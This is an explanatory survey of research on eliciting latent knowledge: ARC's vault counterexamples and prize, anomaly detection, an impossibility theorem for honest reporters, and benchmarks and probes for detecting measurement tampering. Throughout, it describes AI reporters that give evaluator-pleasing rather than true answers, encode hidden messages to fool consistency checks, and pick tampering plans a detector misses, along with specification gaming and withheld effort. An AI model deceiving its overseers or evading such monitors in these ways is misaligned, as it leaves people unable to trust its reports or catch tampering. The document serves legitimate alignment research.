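Another proposal relies on the order in which the predictor works things out. When the fake screen rips long after the theft, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the footage will reveal the theft. Penalising the reporter for using more of the predictor's computation would therefore favour the direct translator.

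In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is certain to show a safe diamond, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter can then save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut gives the wrong answer if the robber then steals the diamond.

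Finally, designers could compare a reporter's answers across many cases and penalise inconsistency. Suppose that when a robber comes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of tampering with the cameras so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences repeatedly access a particular memory location, which looks harmless but is a step in the tampering. When this happens, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, but people still think it is 1%.

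In these cases, the diamond looks safe about half the time. When it does, people consider a successful defence and tampering equally likely explanations. Across all the cases with this feature, the human simulator therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. If the two were independent, both would be true about 6% of the time, but the human simulator puts the chance of both below 1%. The direct translator puts tampering at 49% and a successful defence at 1%, and the two coincide about as often as they would if they were independent. An evaluator who looked at many cases together could notice this difference.

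A bad reporter could pass this test by starting with the human simulator's answers, looking for suspicious correlations, and adjusting the answers to cancel them. To do so, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, but it might not need to run the full predictor many times. If the predictor's net is 10¹² times as large as the human one, a model only twice as large as the human net might reveal enough of the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues say that this argument is far from conclusive, and that under some consistency check, honest reporting may still take less computation than this strategy.

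If they had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if even one of them reported tampering. A human simulator would not normally report tampering that no person could detect, so one alarm should count for more than many reassuring answers. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

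### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new training strategies. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought overcame all the counterexamples it had listed, and then described new counterexamples to them. It was surprised by the number and quality of the submissions, but most of them explored approaches that it had already considered.

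One group of proposals started from two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides a theft. The direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds, but the human simulator must give the same answer in both because it relies on what people would conclude from the video. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example when the predictor's latent state changes.

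ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose a person who watched a certain clip would think there was a 70% chance the diamond was safe. The random reporter answers "safe" 70% of the time and "stolen" 30% of the time. It chooses between them by using the numbers in the latent state as a *random seed*, the starting value for a procedure that produces random-looking results. The two worlds have different latent states, so the reporter will give them different answers in about 42% of such pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). It earns a reward for being sensitive to the difference, but its answers are unrelated to which world contains the diamond. ARC had already listed a similar counterexample, so it gave the best proposals in this group honorable mentions.

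Many entrants tried to reward only useful variation. In the most common version, a second AI system tries to reconstruct the predictor's latent state from the reporter's answers. The reporter's reward depends on how accurate the reconstruction is, and random answers would not help the second system much.

But a reporter could hide information in its wording, as a code for the second system. If the designers allow only "yes" and "no", the reporter can hide the code in its answers to questions that the footage does not settle, such as questions about the dark side of the moon. Designers could drop irrelevant questions, but the footage may also leave open whether anyone tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code too. ARC considered it a substantive further assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and awarded prizes to proposals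 that only this stronger counterexample could defeat.

Sam Marks won a prize for the idea of penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a robber might carry out a series of thefts, putting up a fake screen more quickly each time, in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of video, so the footage no longer shows it going up. The human simulator reports a theft the first nine times and then says that the diamond is safe. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts.

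To use this idea, the designers need a way to tell when two worlds are nearly the same. They could compare latent states, but a small change in a latent state might mean a large change in the world. For example, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" can change the description from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator then has to change its answer even though the latent state has barely changed.

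Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, each only slightly different from the last. Direct translation may be the simplest method for the first, weakest predictor, and small updates might preserve it. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly expect systems trained to be honest early on to remain honest.

However, a predictor can acquire a completely new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, it might at first track individual cells and then begin to track gliders as well. The direct translator then has to translate the new method too, even if that method at first contributes little to the forecasts. Adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler, but the resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

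### Checking whether a normal picture has a normal cause

By the end of 2022, ARC had moved almost entirely to *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* had listed as its most promising idea, though still a vague one. The method is to check whether the predictor forecasts a normal picture for the usual reason.

As ARC describes it, the method starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. An algorithm then looks for an explanation, based on the predictor's parameters and inputs, of why the predictor so often forecasts such a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels show an unchanging diamond that looks consistent across all the cameras. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a normal picture, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation applies and flags the plan if it doesn't. Ordinary anomaly detection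 looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing by the predictor, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary.

A real predictor may have many reasons for expecting a normal picture, and even careful designers may be unable to rule out tampering in their training data. ARC therefore assumes a limit on how often bad reasons occur. Suppose that, among the training cases where the diamond appears on camera, nobody tried to steal it in 97%, a locked door stopped a thief in 2.9%, and someone tampered with the cameras in 0.1%. The algorithm can distinguish these reasons but cannot identify which are bad. The designers are confident that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of cases, so any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% might be the complete set of good ones.

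Such a set of good reasons can leave out tampering but must include the locked door. The algorithm flags a new plan if at least one such set fails to explain the picture, which happens when the plan relies on tampering. If the door stops a thief, every such set explains the picture, so the plan passes.

The same rule would flag a clever new defence that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. ARC says the method may work *too* well, because it may flag creative ways of protecting the diamond as readily as tampering. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to find plans that people would not think of. However, ARC points out that a system restricted to familiar causes could still choose actions that no person understands, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the usual reason.

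A second sensor might help to distinguish new defences from tampering. Suppose the pedestal also has a pressure plate. In the training data, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. ARC suggests identifying "the diamond is safe" as the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet. A new defence acts through this point, because it keeps the diamond in place and the diamond produces both readings. A robber who spoofs both sensors can produce the same readings, but they no longer agree for the usual reason. Since the robber is also a common cause of both readings, the algorithm would have to distinguish this cause from the usual one. ARC mostly put the idea on hold in 2022 because whether it works depends on exactly what counts as an explanation.

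Another possible test is to check whether the sensors disagree when a system carries out only part of its plan, since half-finished tampering tends to have this effect. If the plan is to spoof two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will normally still agree. The test fails if a robber is trying to spoof both cameras and the system's plan is to protect them. Carrying out half of that plan leaves one camera unprotected, so the cameras can disagree and the honest plan looks like tampering.

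All these methods need a precise definition of "explanation" and an efficient way to find one in a large network. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition. It also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible under any plan, including its own.

ARC's later work has concentrated on these foundations. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes a move to simple networks with random parameters and a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. You can estimate how often a network produces some output by running it on many random inputs and counting. The conjecture is that an algorithm using the network's internal structure should be able to estimate any such quantity at least as well. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, gives a similar goal for ARC's current work and lists a progress update on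 "competing with sampling" among its outputs. This work could eventually show what a good explanation is, but networks with random parameters have not learned anything about diamonds or cameras, so experiments on them cannot show whether the method detects tampering. Other researchers have tested anomaly detectors on trained language models, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports good results on some tasks but not all.

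Christiano explains ARC's current plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which he wrote when he came back to lead the organisation. The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation's behaviour has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He thinks this bet is much riskier and gives it less than a 50% chance of being right.

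He still believes that explanations would let designers train models based on the causes of what they observe, which the vault requires. But he says ARC has not spent much time developing this idea recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

### The odds in 2021 and afterwards

When *Eliciting latent knowledge* appeared, Christiano estimated a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of progress within a year major enough to change the picture qualitatively. His co-authors had different estimates, but he and they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand far better what makes the problem difficult. Several of their ideas seemed to overcome the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure that there was any fundamental difficulty.

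A year later, ARC had a new research direction and a longer list of counterexamples, but no solution. It also had not defined the explanations that its new approach needed. This is some progress towards understanding the difficulty, but it falls short of the more hopeful outcome.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. This estimate is about whether ARC can learn to explain trained networks automatically and efficiently in time. His earlier 50% estimate for ELK was about whether a solution exists, so the 10% is not a revision of it. He thinks there is a significant chance that, if the attempt fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

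## What has been proved about training honest answers

Christiano and colleagues argued from counterexamples, each describing how one training method could produce a human simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that extends the central counterexample to a whole class of training methods. They also prove that, under some conditions, rewarding correct answers does lead to honest ones.

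### Truthful answers and honest answers

The paper's running example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers receive the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but nobody measures sunshine. A variable is *latent* for someone who cannot observe it directly, so sunshine is latent for both the system and the developers, although the system may be able to infer it from the measurements.

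Eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions. The system may have more information than they do, or it may draw better inferences. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser scans, but only the drone can turn them into shapes and distances.

Developers can reward answers based only on what they themselves observe. Within that limit, they choose a *training strategy*, which consists of an objective that scores the answers, a procedure that selects the training situations, and an algorithm that produces the trained system.

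An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside, and whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. His call is also honest but not truthful, though he had the information he needed and the error came from his bad model of the world.

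This definition of honesty requires the system to give its best guess, but not to say how confident it is. In the vault with 1,000 plans, the looping plan kept the diamond safe with probability 0.30, whatever the video showed, so the honest answer is "gone", which would be false 30% of the time. If the probability were 0.51, the honest answer would be "safe", and the owner would not be told about the 49% chance of a theft.

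Finally, a system is *robustly capable* if it follows the best-scoring policy in every situation within some range. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows zero, but the developers check the answers against another station. A robustly capable system that learns about the jam stops answering "no wind" and works out the wind speed from the other measurements.

### When rewarding truth produces honesty

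Developers can reward correct answers, but they usually can't reward honesty directly because they can't see what a system believes. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding correct answers is equivalent to rewarding honesty. If the system's observations always determine the answer, and the system is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The first referee's observations don't always determine the answer, because his linesmen sometimes mislead him.

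The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. They showed that a system which performs almost optimally across many changes to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. If the system's score is never more than δ below the best possible score, its model's probabilities are wrong by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. When the observations determine the answer, a perfect model gives the true value a probability of 1, so the system's model gives it at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the true value is the system's best guess, so an honest answer is true.

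The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the situation and the system's answers don't affect its score by changing the world. A reporter graded against labels meets the second condition, but one whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out may not, if its score depends on what happens to the diamond afterwards.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the observations do not settle the question. If an infallible video review later checks every call, a referee paid for correct calls earns the most by calling whatever he thinks is most likely. But developers have no infallible way to check answers to the questions they most want to ask.

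### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation. Lemma 1 concerns a strategy that may output any system that performs optimally in training. It states that the strategy may output a system that pursues the wrong goal if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very different behaviour outside training.

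The proof uses a system that pursues the wrong goal optimally in every situation. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, so it gets the highest possible score and is one of the systems the strategy may output. In some situation outside training, it competently pursues the wrong goal and does very badly on the intended one. Friedl and colleagues use the established term for this, *goal misgeneralisation*.

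For question answering, let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's verdict, and D the system's answer. In simplified form, the two goals are

- intended goal: score 1 if D = Y, otherwise 0;
- wrong goal: score 1 if D = E, otherwise 0.

A system that pursues the second goal is an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is the special case where the evaluator is a person.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is *learnable* if, given what the system observes, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The score depends on matching the verdict, so the best policy is to answer with the best guess about the verdict. Every robustly capable system follows this policy, so when a mistake is learnable, the system gives an answer it considers less likely to be true.

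Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy, and the system can detect the swap. If the copy fools the people who label the footage 60% of the time, a capable system answers "safe", because that matches the label more often than "gone" does. If the copy fools them only 40% of the time, the honest answer, "gone", scores higher. Occasional random labelling mistakes don't change this, because the system cannot predict them. So when there are two possible answers, honesty always scores best only if the labellers are right more often than wrong in every kind of case the system can recognise.

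Friedl and colleagues call a system honest only if all its answers are honest. Theorem 5.1 therefore implies that a capable system will be dishonest about questions where the labellers make learnable mistakes, but may be honest about everything else.

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, E always agrees with Y, so the two goals have the same best policies and the environment is ambiguous between them. In situations that would mislead the evaluator, the two goals require different answers. By Lemma 1, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may then output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The Astral Codex Ten post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip.

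### The theorem in the vault

Suppose the vault's reporter is trained only on clear-cut, correctly labelled cases, and then has to judge plans from a stronger planner that can spoof the cameras undetectably. If 50 of the next 1,000 plans hide a theft this way, the direct translator reports all 50 and the human simulator reports none. A million more clear-cut training cases would not have revealed the difference, because both reporters answer those cases correctly.

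The developers might try to add hidden thefts to the training data. What they gain depends on who supplies the labels:

| Hidden thefts in the training data | Theorem that applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | Training may produce the simulator |
| Some, labelled by people who see only the footage | 5.1 | Every robustly capable reporter calls these thefts "safe" |
| Some, labelled correctly by the person who staged them | 5.2 | Training may produce a simulator of this better-informed person |

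In the last row, the danger remains as long as some other kind of theft would fool the evaluator who staged these thefts. It disappears only if the evaluator would be right in every possible situation, because simulating such an evaluator gives the same answers as telling the truth.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given this assumption, the rest of the proof is short. It mainly has to show that the simulator is among the systems that perform optimally in training, which is true even when the labels are perfect.

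Real training methods probably are not indifferent between networks that give identical answers in training. The algorithm may be far more likely to find one of them, for instance because it is simpler. If the developers knew that their method favoured simple solutions and that the direct translator was simpler than the simulator, the theorem would not apply. Christiano and colleagues considered creating such a preference by penalising complexity and computation time. The theorem does not cover those penalties, so the main reason to doubt them is still the counterexamples that Christiano and colleagues gave. A preference that the developers cannot predict might happen to favour honesty, but it would not give them a guarantee.

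The paper's abstract makes a somewhat broader claim, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. But a strategy that scores only behaviour can still favour simple solutions, and the proof covers such a strategy only if it is also indifferent.

The theorem also gives no probabilities. "May output" would be accurate whether training produced the simulator 99 times in 100 or once in a million. The result rules out a guarantee of honesty under its assumptions, but a method without a guarantee could still work almost every time.

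Another way around the problem is to base feedback on the system's internal computations. If developers could see that a reporter computes its answers from the predicted footage and ignores the part of the latent state that tracks the diamond, they could reject it even though its answers in training were perfect. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they name feedback from interpretability methods, which examine such computations, as a direction for future work.

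Both theorems also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. A vault predictor that stores only the contents of each position in space has no variable for "the diamond", so it isn't obvious what an honest answer about the diamond would be. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, yet the impossibility theorem shows that they still get no guarantee. It also seriously restricts Theorem 4.1, which doesn't cover systems whose concepts differ from ours.

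*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make a model's simulation of evaluators useful to developers. The method trains a language model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and includes the level in the model's input. In deployment, the developers ask for answers that would satisfy an "ideal" evaluator. This would be very useful if the model had learned to simulate any evaluator they named. But if training included no ideal evaluator, a model could score just as well by learning to satisfy the best evaluator used in training. The method therefore needs training to favour the first kind of generalisation, whereas Theorem 5.2 assumes no such bias in training.

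### A predictor without goals

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as "Scientist AI". Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed this design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI system is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals, and greatly limits the means to act.

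*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument for honesty formally. Its predictor receives a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. The target is P_n(y | x), the probability that would be assigned by an ideal Bayesian reasoner who started from a broad prior and saw a fixed dataset of n observations. The paper calls the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on the answers' possible effects. Training must not reward the predictor for those effects, so it gives the predictor no direct incentive to learn to steer people.

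This removes one motive for lying, but a human simulator gives wrong answers without any motive to lie, because it has learned to answer a different question.

The design addresses this second problem through the training data. Before training, software rewrites each assertion in a source as a record that somebody made it. For example, a claim on the Flat Earth Society's website becomes a statement that the website made the claim in 2025. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements count as facts. When a source asserts X, the system must also consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation for the assertion.

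In the vault, this would let the owner ask separately about two statements: "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a person who watched the footage said that the diamond is on the pedestal". After a hidden theft, an honest predictor should give the first a low probability and the second a high one. A direct translator answers the question about the diamond, while a human simulator answers the question about what the person said, whichever one the owner asks.

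Bengio and colleagues argue that a network will learn different meanings for facts and claims when they are worded differently. Their reason is that a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts, along with related measurements, so a model that includes the fact can account for the data more compactly than one that treats each claim separately. Different wording does not guarantee this result, and they present it as an assumption that needs testing, for example with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim.

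If the data left the meaning of a statement unclear, the predictor should report the uncertainty. For example, it might give 70% weight to interpreting "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a claim about the diamond, and 30% to interpreting it as a claim about what people would conclude. After a perfectly hidden theft, it would put the probability of "safe" at about 30%. An owner who required 95% would reject the plan, whereas a human simulator would have reported that the diamond was safe.

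Whether Theorem 5.2 applies to this design depends on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches P_n on every query, including queries that no person can check. Training that reliably reached this minimum would select an honest predictor over a simulator that departs from P_n, so the theorem would not cover it. But most of the difficulty lies in meeting this requirement. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for a realistic world, and the paper assumes that training comes close to it on the questions people will ask. The paper also lists what the rewriting software must achieve without giving an algorithm, and it reports no experiments. It does not discuss the impossibility theorem, although Francis Rhys Ward co-authored both works, and there seems to be no other published reply to the theorem.

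Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved eliciting latent knowledge. Part of their answer is an *explainer*, which proposes the intermediate statements on which a prediction rests, so that people can inspect them and the predictor can check each one. They concede that the network could still hold beliefs that it cannot express in such statements. Their accuracy condition rules out unjustified confidence but not hidden knowledge, so a predictor whose inner layers represented the theft could answer "50%" and still satisfy it. Under the definition of Friedl and colleagues, an honest system would have to say that the diamond was gone.

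They argue that the system can be safe even so, because dangerous predictors are rare. Their main theorem is the bound

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. After training, that share is therefore at most C · R in every group, and the proof adds up the groups to bound the overall share.

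The bound is useful only if both numbers are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgments, 100 for each of 100 chatbot users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues note that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

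A human simulator's errors are far from independent. They all come from one rule, which makes it wrong about every theft that would fool people, so ten thousand such errors may be almost as likely as one. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misreading could be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with what else the predictor has learned about how statements fit together, but they have not proved this for any specific case.

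## Experiments on detecting tampering

Experiments can measure how much tampering a method catches, even if the method comes with no guarantee. They require cases where the experimenters know the truth and can hide it from the detector. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four text datasets of such cases for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023).

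### Four datasets with known answers

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the *trusted* examples, the situation is simple enough for people to follow, and every measurement matches the truth. The *untrusted* examples cover more complicated situations, where the measurements can be wrong. A detector can learn from the texts and measurements in both sets, but the true answers for the untrusted examples stay hidden until scoring. Among examples where every measurement is positive, the detector has to separate *real positives*, where the outcome is good, from *fake positives*, where the outcome is bad.

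One dataset is a version of the SmartVault in the programming language Python. The vault is a list that starts out containing a diamond. Pieces of code for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the program, and three checks report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's text description mentions a diamond. One of the fake positives works like this:

| Step | What is in the list afterwards |
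|---|---|
| The program creates the vault | Diamond |
| The protector makes the shine check always return 5, the value for a diamond | Diamond |
| The protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front | Rock, diamond |
| The protector makes the vault's description always mention a diamond | Rock, diamond |
| The robber takes the last item | Rock |

All three checks are positive, although the diamond is gone. In a similar-looking real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, and the robber takes the glass. The checks are positive again, this time because the diamond is still there.

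The researchers wrote 29 easy code templates, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones, which can. They generated 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so a theft occurred in one in five cases with three positive checks.

The other datasets move away from the vault:

- **Stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI system plans to earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. In one fake positive, the system plans to forge the website and the records instead of earning the money. Some honest stories involve hacking or forgery too, which makes the task harder.
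- **Text properties.** A language model edits a passage according to a list of conditions, and the detector has to work out whether the last condition held. If it did, the edited passage contains joy, predictions and a reference to a film. Other conditions can trigger similar edits, which produce the same measurements.
- **Function correctness.** The measurements are the results of 5 to 10 tests of a short program, and the detector has to work out whether the program is correct. One program that should add two numbers doubles the first number instead. It still passes the tests for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

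No AI system tampered with anything in these experiments, because the researchers built the discrepancies into the data themselves.

### The detection methods and their scores

Every method starts from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements from the text, which corresponds to the vault's predictor. One baseline trains this kind of model on the trusted examples alone. In those examples, all the measurements are positive exactly when the outcome is good, so the model may learn to predict either one. The same ambiguity arises between the direct translator and the human simulator. Another baseline uses the model's confidence that all the measurements will be positive, which helps if that confidence is lower when the prediction depends on an unusual trick.

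Most of the other methods train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's *activations* as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text.

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that an attempt at tampering only half succeeded. The probe may pick up internal signs of tampering that are also present when an attempt succeeds completely.
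- *Dirtiness probing* trains the probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives. It relies on fake positives being less like the trusted examples than real positives are.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that separates all-positive untrusted cases from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. The probe has to use some other information, which might be the truth.
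- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out part of the untrusted data when it trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The aim is for this prediction to depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

The researchers trained a probe on the true answers to serve as a ceiling. They scored all methods by *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

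| Dataset | Compared with the baselines | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Four methods do much better | Unclear |
| Stories | The three probing methods listed above do better, and probing for evidence of tampering does best | Well below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing do better | Clearly below |
| Function correctness | No method does significantly better | Far below |

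It is unclear how close the methods come to the ceiling for the vault because the paper contradicts itself. According to its discussion of the results, every method falls well short of the ceiling, but in its summary table four methods come close.

The poor results on function correctness may be due more to the predictor than to the detectors. The model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the checks on the vault. Even the probe trained on true answers did badly. A detector can find little if the model does not represent whether a program is correct.

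These results are from 2023, and the models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A larger model might represent the truth more clearly, but it might also represent more of what people would conclude from the measurements.

A more lasting limitation, which Roger and colleagues point out, is that the examples were fixed in advance, so nothing searched for cases the detector would miss. Suppose a detector flags 95 of the 100 tampering plans available to a planner, and the planner discards every flagged plan and picks the highest-scoring plan left. It will still tamper if one of the five missed plans scores higher than every honest plan. A detector's accuracy on a fixed dataset can therefore make it look safer than it would be when a planner uses it.

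### Whether tampering is easier to detect than other hidden facts

Drawing on ARC's work on mechanistic anomaly detection, Roger and colleagues argue that tampering has a structure that makes it easier to detect than hidden facts in general. Half-finished tampering tends to make the sensors disagree, and successful tampering makes them agree for an unusual reason.

The argument requires measurements with more than one bit of information, but these can come from a single sensor. One video might be enough, since a clumsy forgery can be inconsistent from frame to frame.

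The scores roughly fit the argument. The detectors gained most on the vault and story datasets, which have both kinds of structure. In the text-properties dataset, measurements can disagree by chance, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering. In the function dataset, an ordinary bug can make a program pass some tests and fail others. But the datasets also differ in size, difficulty and the models used, so results from four datasets can't show that structure caused the larger gains.

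Roger and colleagues call their view speculative and describe several ways it could fail. Some tampering might leave no trace even when it goes wrong. Protecting the cameras against someone else's tampering can also look like tampering, as in ARC's test with half-finished plans. If training penalises a system for inconsistent measurements, the system will produce few of the half-failed attempts that the best probe learns from. People could stage such attempts, or the designers could train a copy of the system to tamper in a safer environment, but the experiments included neither approach.

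One objection to treating tampering as a separate problem is that the boundary between it and other kinds of gaming is blurred. For example, the program that doubles its first input passes its tests without tampering with them, because the tests are too weak. Roger and colleagues count measurement tampering as one type of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. The boundary matters in practice because a detector that looks for signs of interference will miss a system that exploits a weak test.

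Important tasks may also lack enough independent measurements. A power plant's operator can measure its output in several ways, and Roger and colleagues think tampering detection would make it possible to oversee many tasks with such concrete, short-term results. They accept that other tasks may not fit, and give the example of AI alignment, where people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it. A system could then hold back good work without tampering with anything. Detecting tampering also provides little information about effects outside the measured area, so accurate meters at the power plant would not show what the system did elsewhere.

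### Models trained to give wrong answers

In the function dataset, it was unclear whether the model had worked out the truth at all. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to give both right and wrong answers to the same questions. The model should answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 25 + 13 = 38 and accepts 25 + 13 = 48. In another task, Bob treats the largest city in a region as its capital.

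The team made 12 datasets and trained eight language models separately on each, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. This matches the vault, where people can label only the simple cases.

Probes could still find the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. More usefully, the best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions after training only on Alice's easy ones. That is about three-quarters of the way from the 0.53 of a probe that follows Bob's answers to the 0.87 of one that follows Alice's. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

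The probes could have failed in the same way as a reporter. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to track either. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while some in the later layers tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a way to choose a layer without using Bob's questions: pick the earliest layer whose probe performs nearly as well as the best one on the training task.

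*Contrast-consistent search*, which needs almost no labels, looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It recovered 54% of the gap with Alice's easy questions but only 15% with all the questions. Adding hard questions without answers made it worse, which is disappointing because the method's main attraction is that it can use such questions.

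*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared probes with ordinary language-model outputs and found that most disagreements occurred where one of the two was uncertain. A correct probe and a wrong output therefore do not always mean that a model clearly represents the truth but outputs something else. Quirky models are a cleaner test because their training deliberately separates the output from the truth, but this also makes them artificial. They were trained to state the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, whereas nobody has trained the vault's predictor to state whether the diamond is safe. The questions also have answers that people already know, so the tests don't show what happens when a model represents something in concepts that people lack.

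Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case deviated from this pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal case contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one the name "Bob", so a detector could do well by flagging the unfamiliar name.

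*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested this suspicion using 16 names for people who answer correctly and 16 for people who make Bob's mistakes. It trained the detectors on questions with four of the reliable names and tested them on questions with different names of both kinds, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a clue. Detection became harder on nearly every dataset, and much harder on many.

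The results also depended heavily on the model. When detectors could use unlabelled test questions as well as trusted ones, the best method averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average score was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements did much worse than a similar probe did in earlier work on models with hidden harmful behaviour. The study concludes that such detectors may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

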